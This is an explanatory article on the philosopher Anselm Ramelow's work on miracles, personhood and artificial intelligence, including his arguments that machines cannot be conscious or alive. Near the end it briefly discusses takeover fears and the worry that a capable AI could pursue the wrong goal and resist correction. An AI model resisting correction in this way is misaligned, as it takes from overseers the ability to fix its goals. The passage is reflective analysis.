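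Ramelow translated the opening chapter, in which Spaemann asks what people mean by "God". Spaemann answers that they mean a being in whom absolute power and absolute goodness are inseparable. He thought that religions could mean the same God despite some, but not all, differences in their descriptions.

In the abstract of his own chapter, "The God of Miracles", Ramelow (2014) says that a God who works miracles must be personal, free and all-powerful, and must act in keeping with the wisdom by which he governs the universe. Much depends on what counts as a miracle. David Hume defined it as a violation of a law of nature. Aquinas thought that a miracle goes beyond the usual order of nature but is not strictly contrary to it because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that all created things naturally respond to God's will.

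Ramelow argues that if a miracle is a spiritual cause interrupting natural ones, then "it occurs in us all the time", whenever someone thinks or judges. This makes miracles seem less strange, but only to readers who already accept his view of the mind, which Almeida did not. Almeida also objected that laws of nature are at least regularities without exceptions, so nothing that happens in a world can break that world's laws. This objection is weaker, since Thomists understand laws as descriptions of what things have the power to do. His complaint that the discussion of Hume omits two important recent books is fairer.

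Almeida's review was harsh about the collection as a whole. He found errors from the table of contents onwards and thought that many of the Thomist chapters engaged little with current philosophy. He recommended three chapters to a wider audience, none by a Thomist. Charles Guth (2018) wrote a two-page review of the book for the *Heythrop Journal*.

Thomists received the collection more favorably. On 8 November 2014 DSPT held a symposium on it, at which the American Thomist Edward Feser commented on the chapters by Ramelow and Dodds. Ramelow replied with a paper, "Three Tensions Concerning Miracles", as Feser (2014) reported in *DSPT symposium papers online*. According to one reader of Feser's blog, the first tension is how God can suspend the laws of nature if they are metaphysically necessary.

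Another reader gave the usual Thomist answer. Fire necessarily has the power to burn, but no created thing can use its powers unless God acts along with it. God can therefore leave the fire unchanged and not cooperate when it would burn someone. Thomists hold that the fire still does the burning, and that God's action does not replace it, in reply to the worry that a power that needs God's help every time is hardly a power at all.

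A miracle by God may be hard to recognise if, as Aquinas believed, angels and demons can also do things that look impossible. Ramelow lectured on this problem in 2013, and in 2015 he published an article on how Aquinas would tell divine revelation from deception. He spoke about the problem again in April 2025 at a Thomistic Institute retreat in Oakland, and the institute released the talk as a podcast episode, *The Types of Miracles and the Possibility of Demonic Miracles* (2026).

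### Someone and something

Spaemann's book *Persons* starts from ordinary language, in which people ask "what" a thing is but "who" a person is. Spaemann thought this difference was fundamental. Many philosophers since John Locke have defined a person as a being that is aware of itself and remembers its past. By that definition, a newborn is not yet a person, and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one. Spaemann replied that "someone" is not a "something" with extra abilities, and that nothing gradually turns from one into the other. He held that every human being is a person from the start, simply by belonging to the human family.

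Critics ask why belonging to a species should matter so much morally. Spaemann answered, in part, that any test of ability would let some people decide whether others count. This is a good reason to be wary of such tests, but it does not by itself prove that every human being is a person.

Spaemann also thought that persons "have" a nature rather than simply being one. They can step back from their desires, make promises and forgive. In "Delimiting Freedom", Ramelow similarly writes that people can take their whole life in their hands and give it away, as in a vow.

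The distinction between who and what has a theological background. Early Christian theologians described God as three persons with one nature and Christ as one person with two, so they had to distinguish "person" from "nature". In 2013 Ramelow published an article on whether the Judeo-Christian concept of the person is consistent, and in 2019 a reply to the theologian Thomas Weinandy on personhood and consciousness in Christ. He has also written three long essays on Spaemann, about purpose in nature (2019), the meanings of "being" (2024), and art and beauty (2024). His next book is on the philosophy of art.

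## How Ramelow came to write about artificial intelligence

Ramelow came to artificial intelligence through his work on the concept of a person. As department chair, he organised a three-year project at the Dominican School of Philosophy and Theology on "Person, Soul and Consciousness" and applied for a Templeton grant to fund it. In July 2017 the school held a four-day colloquium with the same title. According to the school's *2017 Dominican Colloquium*, philosophers and theologians met to see what each discipline could learn from the other about the human person. Ramelow's paper was the reply to Weinandy about Christ.

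The colloquium also included a panel on AI held under the name of OPTIC, a non-profit network the Dominicans created in 2012. OPTIC wants new technologies to respect human dignity, and it meets technology companies at off-the-record conferences and hackathons, as Fortune (2019) reported. *The (holy) ghost in the machine* (Jenkins, 2018) describes a roundtable at DSPT that month, evidently the same event, where people from business and technology mixed with academics and theologians. Ramelow spoke there about AI and consciousness, drawing on his own work on persons. His order's interest in technology seems to have given him the occasion.

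### From a panel to a regular subject

In April 2018 Ramelow gave two lectures at a Thomistic Institute retreat in Oakland, one called "Artificial Intelligence: Mind or Matter?" and the other on free will. That autumn he spoke to DSPT's master's students about the ethical problems of AI and taught a Berkeley Institute seminar, "Artificial Intelligence in a Human Context". On 12 October he gave a lecture at M.I.T., "The Distinctiveness of Human Intelligence", at the invitation of a Catholic group and the Graduate Student Council, and four days later he lectured at Stanford.

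AI was still a sideline for Ramelow. The notice for his Stanford lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, listed his interests as free will, the philosophy of religion and aesthetics. When he returned to Stanford in October 2025 to give *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul – Can Computers be People, too?*, the organisers added the philosophy of technology to the list. His CV of February 2026 still omits technology from his research areas and mentions it only under current projects.

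He first taught the philosophy of technology at DSPT in autumn 2021, and led a Berkeley Institute seminar on technology the following spring. On 30 November 2022 he lectured in Rome on technology and God. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same day, so he had been speaking about AI for five years before most people had used a chatbot. He did most of his writing on it afterwards:

| Year | Publication | Length or form |
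|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Can Computers Create?" | 8 pages |
| 2022 | "Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology: A Conversation" | 28 pages, with ten others |
| 2022 | "Artificial Intelligence: Religion of Technology" | 6 pages |
| 2024 | "Technology and our Relationship with God" | 28 pages |
| 2024 | "Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge to Human Freedom" | 4 pages |
| 2024 | "Is Self-Conscious AI Possible?" | Online essay |
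| 2024 | "In A.I., Mind Does not Matter" | 33 pages |
| 2024 | *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* | Book, with nineteen others |
| 2025 | "AI Algorithms and Human Free Will: How New Is the Challenge?" | 14 pages |
| 2025 | *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Co-authored book |
| Forthcoming | "Can 'A.I.' be Alive? Machines, Plants and Animals" | Article |

The 2025 chapter on free will is in a collection edited by the theologian Ted Peters. Peters had been a plenary speaker at the 2017 colloquium, according to Thomistica's *Person, Soul, & Consciousness* (2016).

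On 17 May 2024, Ramelow lectured at Google's headquarters on the ethics and spirituality of AI, and discussed how computers both help and change people. In June 2025 he gave four lectures on machine personhood, ethics, predictive AI and God at Civitas Dei, a summer fellowship at the Catholic University of America in Washington. These topics cover nearly everything he has written about AI.

### The Vatican's research group

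The AI Research Group works for the Centre for Digital Culture, part of the Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education. With help from Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California, the Centre invited North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists to join. According to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2024), the group planned to meet in March 2020 but met online instead because of the pandemic. Three working groups met monthly until September 2022, when the members gathered at Santa Clara and decided to write a joint position paper. They largely finished it in Rome in June 2023.

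The paper became *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*. Its four lead authors, Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales, also edited it. Ramelow and his DSPT colleague Margarita Vega are two of its sixteen contributing authors. The first half of the book covers his usual subjects, with chapters on the human person, consciousness, AI that seems personal, and the encounter with God. But the table of contents doesn't name the chapters' authors, so it doesn't show which of them, if any, he worked on.

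The 2022 "Conversation" in the *Journal of Moral Theology* evidently came from the same group. Ten of its eleven participants co-wrote the book, and the eleventh, Levi Checketts, is thanked in the acknowledgements for taking part in earlier discussions. Scherz and Brian Patrick Green edited the group's second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Ramelow also lists among his co-authored works.

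In January 2025 the same dicastery and the Vatican's doctrinal office issued *Antiqua et nova*, an official document on AI. It distinguishes two uses of the word "intelligence". In people it is a faculty of the whole person, whereas in AI it refers to performing certain functions. Ramelow's arguments depend on much the same distinction.

### Why a computer cannot be someone

Ramelow thinks philosophy can prove that AI will never be intelligent. Some Catholics reach the same conclusion without much argument. David Chiang, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, told Jenkins in 2018 that he did not believe AI would ever be intelligent, but admitted that this was "an article of faith" for him.

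The Society of Catholic Scientists' *Self-conscious A.I.?* gives a short version of the proof. The essay is unsigned but almost certainly Ramelow's, since it cites "In A.I., Mind Does not Matter" as forthcoming and uses the briefcase comparison from "Delimiting Freedom". The forthcoming citation dates it to about 2024, and it may be a version of "Is Self-Conscious AI Possible?", which came out that June.

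Ramelow begins with what animals have and machines lack. When a dog smells food, the smell feels a certain way to it; philosophers call such felt qualities "qualia". The smell, the sight of the bowl and the hunger all belong to one field of consciousness. The dog's experience is also about something, the food, and philosophers call this property "intentionality". Ramelow holds that all three features are immaterial, and that nothing in a computer requires us to suppose it has them.

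Ramelow draws on two well-known thought experiments for support. In his September 2024 lecture *Can Machines be People, Too?* (Ramelow, 2025), he discussed Thomas Nagel's argument that one could know everything about a bat's brain and still not know what it is like to be a bat. In his June 2025 lecture *Mind, Matter, and Life* (Ramelow, 2025), he discussed John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

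Ramelow's more original argument is about self-consciousness. The thought of "everything" includes itself, because it is also something, and the thought "I" includes itself, because it is part of the person who thinks it. But a material thing has its parts outside one another, so it can only relate one part to another. A hand can touch a head, and half a sheet of paper can fold onto the other half. The whole sheet, however, cannot touch the whole of itself unless it shrinks to a point, which is not material. Aquinas had already argued that the intellect cannot be a body because it reflects on the whole of itself.

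Ramelow does not consider a printer that flashes "I am out of ink" self-conscious, because only the people who read the message take it to be about the printer. Nor does he consider a thermostat self-conscious, although its output affects its later input. It reacts to what it did a moment ago, whereas self-consciousness is a relation to oneself here and now.

He adds that the self is simple. People have a sense of who they are without assembling it from parts, and he claims that even patients with dementia never lose it. Everything material has parts, so Ramelow thinks computers are "not simple enough", and building more complex ones will not help. He cites Leibniz, who thought the simplest things in the universe must be minds.

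He explains creativity in a similar way, arguing that people improve their work because they can step back from it, and from themselves, and be dissatisfied. His "Can Computers Create?" appeared in 2019, when computer-generated pictures and prose were still mostly curiosities. By December 2025, when he gave a talk called "Can Computers Create Art?", chatbots could criticise and rewrite their own drafts. This does not refute his view, because he would say that the program is only processing its earlier output, but he can no longer point to the results as evidence for it.

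### The functionalist reply

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by what it does, such as how it responds to the senses, affects other states and guides behaviour. Anything that plays the role of pain would then be pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. On this view, a computer with the right organisation would have a mind, but which organisation is right remains an open question.

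A functionalist can reply to Searle that the man in the room is only one component. The whole system of man, rulebook and stored symbols might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, but functionalists were not convinced.

The argument about self-reference is more vulnerable, because thinking about something means representing it, not physically containing it. A briefcase cannot fit inside itself, but a map of Berkeley on a wall in Berkeley can show the building it hangs in. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete source code, called "quines" after W. V. O. Quine, whom Ramelow quotes on the meaning of "everything".

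Ramelow would presumably say of a quine, as he does of the printer, that its output is a self-description only for someone who can read it. But then the argument depends on his earlier claim that matter cannot be about anything. That claim already implies that computers have no thoughts at all, so he doesn't need to show that they lack this one. If the claim is false and matter can represent things, it can also represent itself.

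Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the simplicity of the thought "I" does not prove that the soul is simple, because many things acting together could produce a simple thought. Ramelow has taught a course on that book, but in this essay he infers directly from the simplicity of "I" that it is immaterial.

Proving that minds are immaterial would not rule out conscious machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Ramelow also discussed in the 2024 lecture, argues that consciousness is more than physical and that a computer organised like a brain would be conscious. Laws of nature might connect experience with silicon as they connect it with neurons. To rule out conscious machines, Ramelow needs a reason why a computer is the wrong kind of thing to have a mind.

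### Whether a machine could be alive

Thomists find that reason in the difference between organisms and artefacts. A dog is one thing, with its own nature and ends, and its organs exist for the sake of the whole. A computer is a collection of parts that engineers have arranged for their own purposes. For a Thomist the soul is what makes a living body one thing, so a mere collection of parts cannot have one. This is why Ramelow says that machines lack "being" and "unity" as well as consciousness, and why he has recently concentrated on life. In an online lecture for the Angelicum in May 2024 he asked whether AI could be alive, and in autumn 2025 he gave a paper at Notre Dame titled "Machines Are Not Alive".

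This part of his case has some support from people who do not believe in immaterial souls. Ruhr University Bochum (2024) described the work of the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who starts from the fact that organisms have to keep themselves alive, for example by regulating their temperature and blood sugar. A computer could do the same information processing, but it would only simulate the regulation. Wiese suggests that consciousness may be similar, and that a computer might have to meet further conditions to have it rather than simulate it. Unlike Ramelow, he leaves open whether a future machine could meet them.

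Jurado-González (2023), in *Towards a Non-Reactionary Humanistic Approach to AI*, accuses some humanist sceptics of complacency. He thinks they rely on weak arguments and on concepts that science and philosophy have left behind, and defend anything that keeps human beings unique. He recommends working with other disciplines and sometimes suspending judgement. He does not name Ramelow, and the charge only partly fits him. Ramelow relies on thought experiments from 1974 and 1980, and his examples are more often printers and thermostats than language models. But an old argument may still be sound, and no new model could refute or confirm a claim about what matter is.

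### Prediction and free will

In December 2023 Ramelow spoke in Rome about AI and human freedom at a conference on predictive analytics, the use of data to forecast what people will do. His title included the question "How New is the Challenge?", which he used again for his 2025 chapter. Judging by "Delimiting Freedom", he probably thinks the challenge is not very new, since Aquinas already thought that people could be both predictable and free. Medieval astrologers also tried to predict what people would do, though with worse data than an algorithm that predicts what a customer will buy.

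That is a reasonable answer to the worry that accurate predictions disprove free will. In his ethics lecture of June 2025, Ramelow also mentioned *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. If people can always resist their inclinations, such arrests punish them for murders they might never have committed.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Ramelow named it in the title of another Civitas Dei lecture, along with Aquinas on freedom. A company that knows how each user tends to react can get the choices it wants, without forcing anybody, by selecting what to show them. Molina's God governs the world in a similar way, by choosing the situations in which people will freely do what he has planned, though the company knows only probabilities and has much worse motives. Each user still chooses freely, but that is little comfort if a small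 change in what millions of people see can decide an election.

Ramelow accepts that AI has beneficial uses, but he counts deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise, among its dangers. The Gibbons Institute's *The Future of Personhood and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the same 2025 event, explains deskilling using ideas that another Dominican, James Brent, took from Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II. Students who have ChatGPT write their essays become worse at writing and also lose some of their ability to govern themselves. The account concedes that the loss may sometimes be worth it, as when AI finds drug combinations for rare diseases.

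### Technology and God

In *Technology and Our Relationship with God*, Ramelow (2024) argues that technology is not bad, or even a necessary evil, because God is a maker and made people in his image, so they are makers too. He thinks Adam and Eve would have invented things even without the Fall, though perhaps tools for art and communication rather than for warding off evil. He counts language as one such tool, since Adam named the animals in Eden. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that there was no technology before the Fall, and Genesis does credit Cain's descendants with the first metalwork. Ramelow replies that people's relationship with God went wrong, and technology went wrong with it.

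Ramelow thinks that people first used technology to take control and do without God, but that with AI, technology increasingly controls them, like an idol. In a June 2025 lecture, *Technology In Our Relationship With God*, Ramelow (2025) warned against looking to technology for salvation and said that it should be an instrument for ends that people choose. His latest dated statement on AI, the abstract of *AI and the Role of Technology in Our Relationship With God* (Ramelow, 2026), similarly describes machines as starting to turn into a kind of god. A Catholic blog reposted the abstract in May 2026, but the talk itself may be older.

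Ramelow came closest to discussing catastrophic risk from AI at the Wonder Conference in Dallas in January 2023. Kurzynski (2023) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Ramelow described four predictions: people will destroy AI because it has become too powerful, AI will destroy people because it considers them a threat, AI will worship its makers, or people will worship AI to keep it happy. Ramelow rejected all four. He thought the first two wrongly assumed that AI would be combative like humans, and he considered the other two idolatry.

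In *Self-conscious A.I.?* he adds that people need not fear a computer becoming self-conscious and taking over the world. He argues that self-improvement requires self-reflection, and that "no computer has ever built a better computer than itself". That was a fair point in about 2024, but it is much less convincing now that Anthropic uses Claude, its own AI model, for much of its coding, so that Claude helps to build its successors. His argument that machines are not conscious does not depend on this point, since he can say that Claude does this work without being aware of itself.

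Ramelow's reassurance depends on whether AI can help to build better AI without being conscious. If it can, showing that AI isn't conscious does not show that it is safe. Many people who worry about AI fear that a very capable system, without being angry or ambitious, will pursue the wrong goal and resist correction because correction would get in the way. Ramelow says that technology is coming to rule people's lives, so he already accepts that something without a mind can have that kind of power. He expects it to get that power because people defer to it.

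None of the titles in Ramelow's CV is about regulating AI or controlling it by technical means. He helped to write *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*. In its foreword, Monsignor Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture department writes that civil society, not only technology companies and politicians, should have a say in regulation.
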